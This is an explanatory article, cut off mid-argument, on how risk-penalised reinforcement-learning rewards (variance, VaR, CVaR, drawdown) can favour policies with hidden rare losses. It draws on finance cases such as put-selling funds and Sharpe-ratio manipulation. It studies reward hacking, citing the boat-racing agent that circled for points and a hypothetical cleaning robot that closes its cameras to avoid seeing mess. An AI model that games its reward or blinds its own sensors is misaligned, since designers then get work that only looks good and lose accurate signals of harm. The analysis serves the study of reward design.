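# Whether risk-penalised reward functions can be gamed by hiding tail losses

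## What is a risk-penalised reward, and what does it mean to hide a tail loss?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A risk-penalised reward is a training target that subtracts a penalty for risk from that reward, so that the agent avoids rare, very large losses. Designers use it when a good average does not make up for an occasional disaster. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, give the example of a factory controller that achieves high average quality but occasionally drives the process into an unstable region, damaging equipment and wasting material. They say portfolio management, autonomous driving, clinical decisions and energy grids have the same need.

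A tail loss, named for the thin far end of a distribution of outcomes, is a large loss that occurs in a small share of episodes. A risk penalty helps only if it lowers the scores of policies that carry such losses. A tail loss is hidden when the agent's score includes little or no penalty for it, even if no human or machine set out to conceal it.

### The penalised objective

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and training searches for a policy that scores well. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in that run. Many formulations also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Most environments involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns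 in different episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies by their average return and ignores the spread.

A penalised objective adds a second term:

score(π) = E[G] − λ · R(π)

Here π is the policy, E[G] its average return, R(π) a measure of its risk or cost, and λ the penalty weight, which sets how much average return the designer will give up for less risk. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) state the objective in this general form in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*. They add that the designer must choose a risk term that describes the goal accurately and can be optimised efficiently. But a term that is easy to optimise may poorly describe what the designer fears.

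The classic choice for R is variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean. According to Panda and colleagues, variance is appealing because the practitioner controls the trade-off with a single number, the method extends Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory to sequences of decisions, and nobody has to model the whole distribution of returns. But leaving out the rest of the distribution means that two policies with the same mean and variance get the same score, however bad their worst episodes are. Cacciamani and colleagues point out that variance also penalises unexpectedly high returns as heavily as unexpectedly low ones.

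Value at risk (VaR) at the 1% level is the return that the worst 1% of episodes fall at or below. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), or expected shortfall, is the average return over that worst 1%. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and expected shortfall as the expected loss in them. Here both are expressed as returns, so higher values are safer, and a penalty based on CVaR sets R(π) to minus the CVaR.

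Some designers record a separate cost alongside the reward, such as a count of collisions, and put a limit on it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with this kind of problem and replaces the sum of discounted costs with its CVaR, so that the limit applies to the outcomes with the highest costs. The limit can also apply to the variance of return, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes. Maximising return under such a limit is a constrained problem. The alternative is to multiply the cost by λ and subtract it, so that the cost replaces R in the formula above.

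### Two policies and a designer

Policy A returns 0.6 or 1.6 with equal chance, so its mean is 1.1. Policy B returns 1.2 except in 1 episode in 1,000, when it returns −10, so its mean is 0.999 × 1.2 − 0.001 × 10 = 1.1888. B is a tail-risk policy, meaning that it usually gains a little but on rare occasions loses a lot.

Suppose the designer would refuse B, even though its average is higher by 0.0888. This is an ordinary preference. Skalse and Abate (2024) give a similar case in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, where someone prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5.

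If the designer counts the bad outcome as −x and takes every other return at face value, B is worth 1.1988 − 0.001x, which falls below A's 1.1 once x exceeds 98.8. A designer who rejects B therefore treats the loss as about ten times worse than its face value, perhaps because −10 understates the damage or because a loss of that size is unacceptable even at those odds. A designer who thinks −10 is the right figure and cares only about averages should prefer B, and an agent that learns B for that designer has not gamed the reward. Gaming means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly by what the designer wanted, so identifying it requires a view of what the designer wanted.

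With λ at zero, training favours B. To reverse the ranking, the penalty must charge B at least 0.0888 more than it charges A:

λ · (R(B) − R(A)) > 0.0888

B's loss escapes when the actual difference falls short of that figure.

B also shows why CVaR must be defined carefully. Its 1% VaR is 1.2, because the loss makes up only a tenth of the worst 1% of episodes. Averaging all returns at or below the VaR therefore includes every episode and gives the mean, 1.1888, which hides almost all of the loss before training starts. That formula is valid only for continuous returns. Acerbi and Tasche's *Expected Shortfall* (2001) subtracts the excess when the probability of a return at or below the VaR exceeds the chosen level, and *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) averages the VaR over all levels from 0 to 1%. Either method gives B a CVaR of 0.08, since the worst ten of 1,000 episodes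 are typically one at −10 and nine at 1.2.

### Three ways for the loss to escape

The risk measure can give the loss too little weight, even when the designer has complete data. For example, a loss that occurs once in 1,000 episodes lies beyond the 1% VaR cutoff, so the measure does not reflect its size. Fund managers can inflate a Sharpe ratio (average return above a safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns) in a related way. The penalty used in training can also differ from the risk measure in the designer's formula. Panda and colleagues use a clipped estimate of variance, and their convergence proof requires only that the estimate stay bounded, not that it approach the true variance. This simplifies training, but the proof then does not guarantee that the penalty tracks the risk.

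A loss can also be absent from the training sample. The chance that 1,000 episodes of B contain no loss is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In such a sample every return is 1.2, so the variance is zero and the VaR and CVaR are both 1.2. Changing the risk measure or the penalty weight would not reveal the missing loss.

Simulators have the same problem, because they may leave out the event or get its probability wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy has a strictly higher value than another in the simulator but a strictly lower value in the real environment. Small errors can be enough. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a policy's value lies between 0 and 100. Suppose also that the simulator misstates the probability of any next-step event by at most 0.001. The paper's formula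 then rules out only those reversals in which the two policies' values differ by more than about 9 points in both the simulator and the real environment. This result applies to average return without a risk penalty.

Finally, the cost signal may not record the loss. A penalty is calculated from a recorded quantity, not from the harm itself. If the sensors or logs miss B's bad episodes, every episode is recorded as 1.2, and running more episodes will not reveal the loss. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats the standard example from Amodei and colleagues (2016), in which a cleaning robot whose reward depends on not seeing any mess might close its cameras. In that example, the agent itself prevents the loss from being recorded. It is probably more common that the designer never thought to measure the harm.

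The right repair depends on which of these has happened. Replacing variance with CVaR does not account for an event missing from the simulator, and running the simulator for longer does not fix a broken sensor.

### Selection without intent

Tail losses can become hidden even if neither the agent nor the training process aims to hide them. Training produces candidate policies and moves towards those that score higher. Suppose some candidates carry rare losses. If the penalty fully accounts for a candidate's losses, the candidate's score drops and training tends to move away from it. If the penalty understates them, the candidate keeps the small, steady gains that came with the risk and can still score well. After enough rounds, the remaining policies are likely to carry disproportionately many losses that the penalty understates.

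OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of gaming by this kind of selection, though it involves no tail loss. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. Circling earned more points, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent planned to cheat.

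*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the central concern in the literature on catastrophic AI risk as an agent that, without malice, causes a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing a goal that fails to capture human intentions. Gaming can include deliberate concealment but does not require it.

### Reward hacking as a formal notion

The most widely used formal account of this problem comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare two reward functions: the true one, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy, on which the agent trains. Write J₁(π) for a policy's value under the proxy and J₂(π) for its value under the true reward. The pair is hackable if, among the policies available, there are two, π and π′, such that

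J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. If π is A and π′ is B, then any penalised score that ranks B above A is hackable with respect to a designer who refuses B.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. It scores cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen at 0, while the owner values them at 1 and 2. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance when it will be.

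The paper's main theorem applies when the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities is also available. In that case, any two reward functions that each distinguish between at least some of the policies are either equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies identically, or hackable. Restricting attention to policies that score near the top on the proxy does not help. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, subject to a small extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies.

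The theorem does not carry over directly to risk penalties, because it concerns average returns under Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate show that such rewards cannot in general express risk aversion in the economist's sense, where the agent maximises the average of a concave function of its return. The penalised score and the preferences of a designer who refuses B may not fit the theorem's assumptions. The definition of hackability still applies, because it depends only on whether two rankings of policies ever disagree. But whether a given risk penalty is hackable has to be worked out case by case.

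Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that the definition is too strict, because it accepts almost no proxy other than the true reward up to scaling. They want a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Their later definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, takes the threshold from a reference policy. A reasonable proxy, one that correlates with the true reward, is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. The two definitions agree about the example, because if A is the reference and B maximises the penalised score, B's true value, as the designer counts it, is below A's.

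Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability, as they define it, is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never reach the policies on which the two rankings disagree. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five.

The definition also does not depend on the size of the harm. Marklund and colleagues object that theoretical results on misspecified objectives typically do not separate suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones, and they propose measuring performance against the value that results if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose that this baseline is 0 for the task that A and B perform. B is then worse than A for any designer who values the loss below −98.8, but it is worse than having no agent only for one who values it below −1,198.8. If the designer's value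 for the loss lies between those figures, an agent that ends up with B has gamed its reward, but the designer is still better off than if nobody had deployed it.

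## Can a policy lower its variance or quantile penalty by taking on tail risk?

A policy can lower its variance or quantile penalty by taking on tail risk, as policy B does. In the table, A and B are scored with a penalty weight λ of 0.5. The quantile penalty is the negative of the 1% VaR.

| Risk term | Value for A | Value for B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.1 | 1.189 |
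| Variance | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.975 | 1.126 |
| 1% VaR | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.789 |

B wins under both penalties, and by a wider margin than with no penalty. It has the lower variance and the higher VaR, so every increase in λ widens the margin.

B's variance is low because its loss is rare. The loss is about 11.2 below the mean, which squares to about 125, but its probability of 1 in 1,000 reduces its contribution to the variance to about 0.125. A never loses anything, yet its variance is 0.25 because its two outcomes are each 0.5 from the mean. Half of that variance comes from the return of 1.6, which no designer would object to. Counting only shortfalls below the mean would remove that half, but it would leave both policies at about 0.125, and B's higher average would still put it ahead unless λ exceeded about 470.

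Penalising good outcomes also gives an agent a reason to waste them. Once λ exceeds 1, an agent that follows A can raise its score by throwing away part of the 1.6, because the fall in variance outweighs the lost return. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) give an extreme case from finance in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*. They imagined an analyst who always knows which firms will beat the others in their industry, and who buys the better half of each industry and bets against the worse half. In US data for 1981 to 1999, an equal mix of these portfolios gained every year, by 64% on average, but its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 because the size of the gain varied. Discarding everything above the worst year's gain would have made the gain the same every year and the ratio infinite.

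Variance at least responds to the size of a loss. If B's bad return were about −19 instead of −10, its score at λ = 0.5 would fall to A's 0.975. The 1% VaR stays at 1.2 however large the loss is, so the size of the loss affects the score only through the average. At λ = 0.5, B has the higher VaR-penalised score until its bad return reaches about −399, whereas its average return drops to A's at −98.8. For this pair of policies, a designer would do better with no penalty than with a VaR penalty. CVaR avoids this particular fault by averaging over the worst 1% of returns.

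### The highest attainable Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the mean return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation (the square root of variance). With a safe rate of zero, A's ratio is 2.2 and B's is 3.36. Goetzmann and colleagues asked how high a fund manager with no skill could push the ratio just by changing the shape of the payoff.

Their market has a set of possible outcomes, or states. State i has a true probability p_i and a risk-neutral probability q_i. The risk-neutral probability is today's price of a contract that pays 1 in state i and nothing otherwise, scaled so that the q_i sum to 1. Investors usually pay more than the expected payoff for a contract that pays out in a crash, so q_i tends to be larger than p_i in crash states.

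Let x_i be the portfolio's return above the safe rate in state i, and let m be its average, Σ p_i x_i. The manager can have any pattern of excess returns for which Σ q_i x_i = 0, which means that the bets cost nothing on balance. Doubling every bet doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so the ratio does not change and the calculation can hold m fixed. At a fixed m, the highest Sharpe ratio belongs to the portfolio with the smallest average squared return, Σ p_i x_i². With multipliers a and b on the two constraints, the expression to minimise is

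L = ½ Σ p_i x_i² + a(m − Σ p_i x_i) + b Σ q_i x_i

Setting its derivative with respect to x_i to zero gives x_i = a − b · q_i/p_i. Averaging that equation with the true probabilities gives m = a − b. Averaging it with the risk-neutral ones gives 0 = a − b Σ q_i²/p_i. Together these yield

x_i = m + b(1 − q_i/p_i), with b = m / (Σ q_i²/p_i − 1)

The variance of this portfolio is b · m, so the highest attainable Sharpe ratio S satisfies

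S² = Σ q_i²/p_i − 1

The best payoff therefore falls linearly as the ratio q_i/p_i rises. That ratio cannot fall below zero, so no state can pay more than m + b. It has no upper limit, so losses can be arbitrarily large in states where insurance is very expensive relative to the real odds. In effect, the manager sells crash insurance and gives up the largest gains.

A small invented market makes the shape visible. Returns are in percentage points above the safe rate.

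| | Crash | Ordinary year | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Risk-neutral probability | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Index | −12 | 0 | 8 |
| Portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio | −15 | 1 | 5 |

The optimised portfolio and the index both average 1 point. The portfolio earns 3 points less than the index in a boom and loses 3 more in a crash, but earns 1 point more in an ordinary year. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.25, against about 0.23 for the index.

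The same result holds for an agent that trades in such a market under a variance penalty. The lowest variance a portfolio can have while earning an average of m is m²/S², so the best penalised score is the maximum of m − λm²/S². The agent reaches this maximum at m = S²/(2λ) by holding the same optimal portfolio. A heavier penalty makes its position smaller but doesn't change the shape of its returns, including the long loss tail.

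Outside markets there are no prices q_i, and the environment limits what a policy can earn, so the derivation can't be used to calculate how far an agent could game the penalty. The mechanism still needs only an environment that usually gives a small reward for accepting the risk of a rare loss, as when a factory saves money by skipping maintenance.

Even in markets, a high Sharpe ratio does not always require a fat loss tail. Goetzmann and colleagues also analysed an index whose returns follow a log-Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. In that case, the ratio of risk-neutral to true probability stops rising once the index has fallen far enough, and the best portfolio has limited losses as well as limited gains. Whether a high Sharpe ratio requires unlimited losses depends on how quickly the price of crash insurance rises relative to the probability of a crash as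 the crash gets larger.

### Two options in a falling market

In their main numerical example, Goetzmann and colleagues use an index with lognormal returns, meaning that the logarithm of its price follows a bell curve. The index has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, and the safe rate is 5%. Its one-year Sharpe ratio is 0.631. Combining derivatives on the index can raise the ratio to at most 0.748. An ordinary fund would need nearly 2 percentage points more expected return a year to match that, even though the manager using derivatives has added no skill.

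Selling two common contracts, put and call options, achieves almost all of this improvement. The seller of a put pays the buyer the amount by which the index ends below an agreed level, called the strike, and the seller of a call pays the amount by which it ends above the strike. Selling calls at a single strike close to the current index level raises the Sharpe ratio to 0.731. Selling puts and calls at two different strikes raises it to 0.743, which is 96% of the possible gain.

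The two-strike portfolio holds $1 of the index, sells 2.58 puts with a strike of 0.88 and sells 0.77 calls with a strike of 1.12. At Black–Scholes prices, the sales bring in about 5 cents. If the index ends the year between 0.88 and 1.12, the manager keeps the index's full return plus those 5 cents. Above 1.12, the manager keeps only 23 cents of each further dollar. Below 0.88, the portfolio loses 3.58 cents for each further cent the index falls.

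In a 40% fall, the $1 of index is worth 60 cents, which is 28 cents below the puts' strike. The portfolio loses 72 cents on the 2.58 puts it sold. Including the 5 cents it received for selling them, it ends up owing 7 cents, while someone who held only the index still has 60 cents.

The Sharpe ratio hardly reflects this outcome, because under the lognormal assumption the index falls by 40% in fewer than one year in 100,000. Large falls are more common in real markets. Yerra and Allam (2026) note in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* that the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 34% in 33 days in February and March 2020. If the options had expired after a fall of that size, the portfolio would have kept about 14% of its value.

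A fund that used a similar strategy failed. Goetzmann and colleagues recount a *Wall Street Journal* report on Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. It offered profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30%. Part of its record appears to have come from selling puts on US share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, an investor, lost nearly $43 million.

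How much the Sharpe ratio can be manipulated also depends on the period over which returns are measured. In the same market, derivatives can raise the one-year ratio by 18.6% but the one-month ratio by only 1.4%, because the index can move further in a year, which leaves more upside to sell. This suggests that a variance penalty on short stretches of an agent's returns would be less open to this manipulation than a penalty on whole-episode returns, at least where returns behave like the index's.

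### Raising the stakes after a bad start

A manager who is partway through an evaluation period can also adjust how much to bet. Goetzmann and colleagues show that, for the rest of the period, the manager should hold the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio S and use borrowing to aim for an average excess return of

m_future = m_past · (1 + 1/S_past²) / (1 + 1/S²)

where m_past and S_past are the average excess return and the Sharpe ratio so far. Suppose that S is 0.6 and that past returns had a standard deviation of 15%. By this formula, a manager who has averaged 14% above the safe rate should aim for about 8% from now on. One who has averaged only 2% should aim for about 30%, which means taking nearly four times as much risk.

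If the past average is zero or negative, the formula no longer applies, and more leverage always raises the expected ratio for the whole period, because large enough future bets outweigh past results. With 40% of the period gone, the ratio for the full period approaches 0.43 as leverage increases, however poor the start was. The manager can get most of that benefit with moderate leverage.

The evidence that real managers behave this way is mixed. Goetzmann and colleagues cite 1996 work by Brown, Harlow and Starks, who found that mutual fund managers took more risk after a poor first half of the year, and later work by Busse, who disputed the finding using daily data. A trained agent could learn to gamble after early losses, even without holding options, if its reward is a Sharpe ratio over a whole episode and it can observe its own record so far.

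### Lo's put-selling fund

Capital Decimation Partners, a hypothetical fund that Andrew Lo of MIT named and described in the *Financial Analysts Journal* in 2001, is the best-known illustration of a good record built on tail risk. According to Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton's blog, the fund sold put options on the S&P 500, used its capital as the collateral that the exchange requires from option sellers, and put its proceeds into larger positions of the same kind.

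Lo simulated the fund on market data from 1992 to 1999. It made money every year and would have turned $100 million into about $2.7 billion, compared with $367 million for the S&P 500. Econbrowser gives the fund's growth as 41% a year with continuous compounding, which is about 51% a year with annual compounding.

No fall large enough to wipe out the fund's capital occurred in those eight years. Hamilton points out that a fund that keeps doing this will eventually meet such a fall and lose everything. The simulated record therefore reflects both the payoff's shape and a lucky period. In the example of A and B, by contrast, B scores better under the penalty even when the calculation includes every loss at its true frequency.

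One of the blog's readers objected that buyers may have overpaid for puts in those years, in which case selling them was a good business. The reader also argued that a seller could buy cheaper puts at a lower strike, which would limit the worst loss while keeping much of the income. Hamilton allows that some such strategies might beat the market on average over the long run, but with much higher risk. An investor who accepts that risk has not been cheated, but it is misleading to rank such a fund by a measure that leaves most of the risk out.

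### Lowering VaR with options

Variance rises at least somewhat when a loss grows, so a manager who games it has to keep the loss rare. To game VaR, the manager only has to move bad outcomes from just inside the cutoff to just beyond it.

This invented case uses the lognormal market from the previous example. The index has a 1% VaR of 0.81 per dollar, a loss of 19%. For each dollar of index, a manager buys one put with a strike of 0.88 and pays for it by selling about 4.5 puts with a strike of 0.80. The 0.80 puts are cheaper because the index ends below 0.80 in only about 0.8% of years.

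If the index ends between 0.80 and 0.88, the purchased put brings the portfolio back up to 0.88. Worse results occur only in the 0.8% of years when the index ends below 0.80, so the 1% VaR improves from 0.81 to 0.88. The average return also rises by about 0.05 percentage points, so any score that combines average return with VaR goes up. But if the index falls 40%, the manager owes 90 cents on the puts sold and ends with minus 2 cents, whereas the index alone would have left 60 cents.

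If the environment offers such trades, training will favour any policy that makes the second-worst percent of outcomes milder by making the worst percent more severe, so an agent could find such a position without understanding quantiles.

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro solved for the best strategy of an investor who must keep VaR within a limit. They found that this investor often holds more risky assets than one with no limit, and consequently loses more when losses occur. The investor in their model is seeking the best result the rule permits, not trying to deceive a regulator. Basak and Shapiro proposed a limit on expected loss as a remedy.

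The problem persists in later models, with some qualifications. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that these push the investor towards insuring the portfolio, which reduces the large losses that Basak and Shapiro had found. In Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg's model of the whole market, investors who manage VaR tend to make prices less volatile, as regulators intend, but sometimes raise the probability of extreme losses.

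A firm can also understate its risk on purpose, and Danielsson and Zhou say this is easy to do without breaking any rule. In *The Emperor has no Clothes*, Daníelsson (2001) warned that VaR may give regulators misleading information about risk.

### The rewards of recent trading agents

Several trading agents from 2025 and 2026 learned from rewards in this family. Their rewards penalise downside deviation, which counts only losses, or drawdown, the portfolio's percentage fall from its highest value so far. Both measures avoid the most obvious flaw of variance, which is that it penalises gains as well as losses, but they can still miss tail risk.

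Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, add up four weighted terms:

reward = w₁ · annualised return − w₂ · downside deviation + w₃ · differential return + w₄ · Treynor ratio

Downside deviation is the square root of the average squared loss, with gains counted as zero. In the running example, A never loses, so its downside deviation is zero, while B's is 0.316. At a weight of 0.5, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.03, so the penalty correctly favours A. This works only if the data include the loss, because B's downside deviation is also zero in any sample where the loss does not occur.

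An agent can also exploit the last two terms. Differential return is the margin by which the portfolio beats a benchmark, and the Treynor ratio is its return above the safe rate. The formula divides both by beta, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio that has sold puts far below the current price hardly moves with the market on ordinary days, so its measured beta can stay small until the market crashes. Dividing by a small beta produces a large reward. Goetzmann and colleagues note that a manager can raise Treynor's measure without limit by reducing beta. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays above a floor of about 0.3, which bounds the reward in theory but does not stop an agent from moving towards the floor.

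They also argue that a reward based on a single measure, such as the Sharpe ratio, can encourage reward hacking, and that combining several measures reduces the danger. Their experiments compare returns and drawdowns on a handful of US technology and retail stocks but include no test with rare, severe losses, so the claim remains untested for tail risk.

The agent in Duong and Huynh (2026), in *PPO-HRAP*, divides its money between cash and a fund that follows the S&P 500, and it can also bet against the fund. Its reward is the logarithm of the portfolio's growth, minus a penalty on any increase in drawdown, minus smaller penalties for frequent trading and for straying from a target. The weight on the drawdown penalty depends on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility:

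λ = max(0, 0.05 · (1 + 0.5z))

where z is the VIX's distance from its average over the past year, in standard deviations. The weight is 0.05 when the VIX is average and reaches 0.125 at most. It falls to zero when the VIX is two standard deviations below average. The agent can therefore build up exposure to a crash in calm markets with little or no penalty, and a crash that starts in a calm market meets a low weight at first. Even at the average weight, a sudden 10% fall costs 0.105 through the growth term and only 0.005 through the drawdown penalty. Most of the protection against ruin comes from the logarithm, which falls without limit as the portfolio approaches zero.

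This agent has less scope for gaming because it cannot sell options, but it can still imitate selling them by trading back and forth. If it buys more as prices fall and sells as they rise, its payoff is roughly that of someone who has sold puts and calls.

In the main test, on data for 2020 to 2022, the agent's largest drawdown was 18.5%, against 34.1% for holding the fund. This difference can't be attributed to the reward alone, because a hand-written rule determined 60% of each position. Duong and Huynh also trained comparison agents with plain penalties on variance and on drawdown, but their results for the drawdown penalty conflict. One run had a largest drawdown of 9.5%, the lowest of any method. A summary of five runs lists the same random seed but gives an average of 35.5% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, which is impossible if one of the five was 9.5%. The comparison therefore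 provides little evidence about whether a plain drawdown penalty works.

Yerra and Allam penalise the square of the drawdown at every step, so a 40% drawdown is penalised sixteen times as heavily as a 10% one. This weights large losses sensibly, but the penalty responds only to losses that have already happened. Until a crash comes, a policy that collects small premiums for bearing crash risk has almost no drawdown, and its record looks better than that of a policy with ordinary ups and downs. Yerra and Allam trained their agent on data from 2013 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 to 2023, which included the crash of early 2020. The agent earned less than an equal-weighted holding of the same thirty stocks and had a larger maximum drawdown, 42.5% against 36.7%.

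A large drawdown in the test is not evidence of gaming, because the agent may have learned poorly or the market may have changed after 2018. Yerra and Allam do not claim that the agent scored well on its reward by hiding risk. These three papers show that designers use rewards with these gaps, but none reports a trained agent exploiting one.

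## Does averaging over the worst outcomes close the gap?

CVaR, which averages over the worst outcomes, closes part of the gap. At the 1% level, it is 0.6 for policy A and 0.08 for policy B. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, A scores 1.4 and B about 1.23. Any weight above about 0.17 puts A ahead, whereas a larger weight on variance or VaR only widened B's lead. CVaR also keeps falling as the loss grows. If B's bad return were −20, its CVaR would be −0.92.

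CVaR also penalises the option trade that improved VaR in the lognormal market. The trade lowers the 1% CVaR of a dollar invested in the index from about 0.77 to below 0.75.

For this reason, the Basel III accord replaced VaR with expected shortfall, or CVaR, as the official measure of market risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, had cited VaR's inability to capture tail risk in a May 2012 consultation paper, quoted in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024).

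### Coherence

CVaR also became a standard because it is coherent. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath introduced this term in 1999 for risk measures with a short list of sensible properties. Writing R for risk and X and Y for two uncertain returns, the main ones are:

- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every outcome, X has no more risk than Y.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount a to the return lowers the risk by a.
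- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) is at most R(X) + R(Y), so combining positions never creates risk.
- Positive homogeneity: R(kX) = k · R(X) for any positive k, so doubling a position doubles its risk.

Variance fails the first test, since an agent can lower it by throwing away part of a good outcome. VaR fails the third. Suppose two independent gambles each lose 10 with probability 0.8% and otherwise return zero. Each has a 1% VaR of zero, but together they produce at least one loss in about 1.6% of cases, so their combined VaR is −10. A limit on VaR would therefore allow each gamble alone and forbid the pair. CVaR is −8 for each gamble and about −10.1 for the pair, a smaller loss than the −16 obtained by adding the separate figures.

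A coherent risk measure may still not suit the task. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin and stops at zero. The risk that matters is bankruptcy within the next k tosses. A gambler with one dollar is close to ruin but can lose only that dollar, while a gambler with more than k dollars cannot go bankrupt within k tosses but faces much larger swings. They argue that optimising variance, VaR or CVaR is a poor choice here. All three measure losses in dollars, so the poorer gambler looks safer unless the designer adds a penalty for bankruptcy itself.

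### Offsetting a catastrophe within the tail

Nine tenths of B's worst 1% of episodes are ordinary, so a higher ordinary return raises B's CVaR. If the ordinary return is c, B's CVaR is 0.9c − 1, which exceeds A's 0.6 when c is above about 1.78. B then has a higher average and a higher CVaR than A, so no penalty weight can put A ahead, even though B's loss is as large and as frequent as before. With λ at 0.5, B needs an ordinary return of only about 1.32 to beat A on the penalised score.

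A designer who counts the loss of 10 as −10 should welcome the change, but one who counts it as −1,000 would refuse B at either figure.

Making the loss rarer and larger also works. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, describe expected shortfall (CVaR) as the ordinary mean applied to the tail of the distribution. CVaR is therefore risk-neutral within the worst 1% of episodes, just as the plain average is over all episodes. The table keeps B's ordinary return at 1.2 and changes only the loss.

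| Bad return | Frequency | Contribution to CVaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 in 1,000 | −1 | 0.080 |
| −100 | 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 0.188 |
| −1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −1 | 0.199 |

The three losses count equally, and the CVaR even rises slightly down the table, because more of the worst 1% are ordinary episodes when the loss is rarer.

These trades have an exchange rate. Suppose that a policy with a sure return can add a gamble that gains g in most episodes and loses M with a small probability q. For q below 1%, the gamble changes the CVaR by

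(1 − 100q) · g − 100 · q · M

When q is very small, this is positive if g exceeds about 100 times q · M, the expected loss. CVaR at the 1% level therefore weights a very rare loss at up to 100 times its expected size, and so rejects many gambles that a plain average would accept. But the penalised score also includes the average, which reduces the multiple to (1 + 100λ)/(1 + λ). This is 34 at λ = 0.5, and no value of λ can raise it to 100. If a designer regards a catastrophe as 200 times worse than its recorded size, some gambles will raise the score and still be unacceptable. Averaging over the worst 0.1% would raise the limit on the multiple to 1,000, but estimating that average would take many more episodes.

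### Traders whom a CVaR limit does not restrain

A stronger result concerns traders who care little about how large a loss is. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often behave this way because each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Economists call such preferences S-shaped, after the graph of satisfaction against money. These preferences can also be rational, since a trader who brings down a bank loses a job and a reputation however many billions the bank loses.

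Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, proved that a limit on expected shortfall may not restrain such a trader at all. They assume a complete market, where the trader can buy or sell any pattern of payoffs. They also assume that the price of a claim on the worst states, relative to their probability, grows without bound. Under these assumptions, the trader can get as close to the highest possible satisfaction with the shortfall limit as without it.

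The proof uses a payoff with two levels, a gain k₁ and a rare loss k₂ with probability α. If the worst 1% of outcomes must average at least zero, the trader can choose the loss so that

α · k₂ + (0.01 − α) · k₁ = 0

With a gain of 1.2, the limit allows a loss of 10.8 at odds of 1 in 1,000, or 118.8 at odds of 1 in 10,000. If the trader's distress grows with the square root of the loss, the expected distress is 0.0033 in the first case and 0.0011 in the second, so the trader prefers the rarer, larger loss. The trader pays for the gain by selling claims on the worst states. Because those claims become ever more expensive relative to their odds, the trader can finance a gain of any size if α is small enough.

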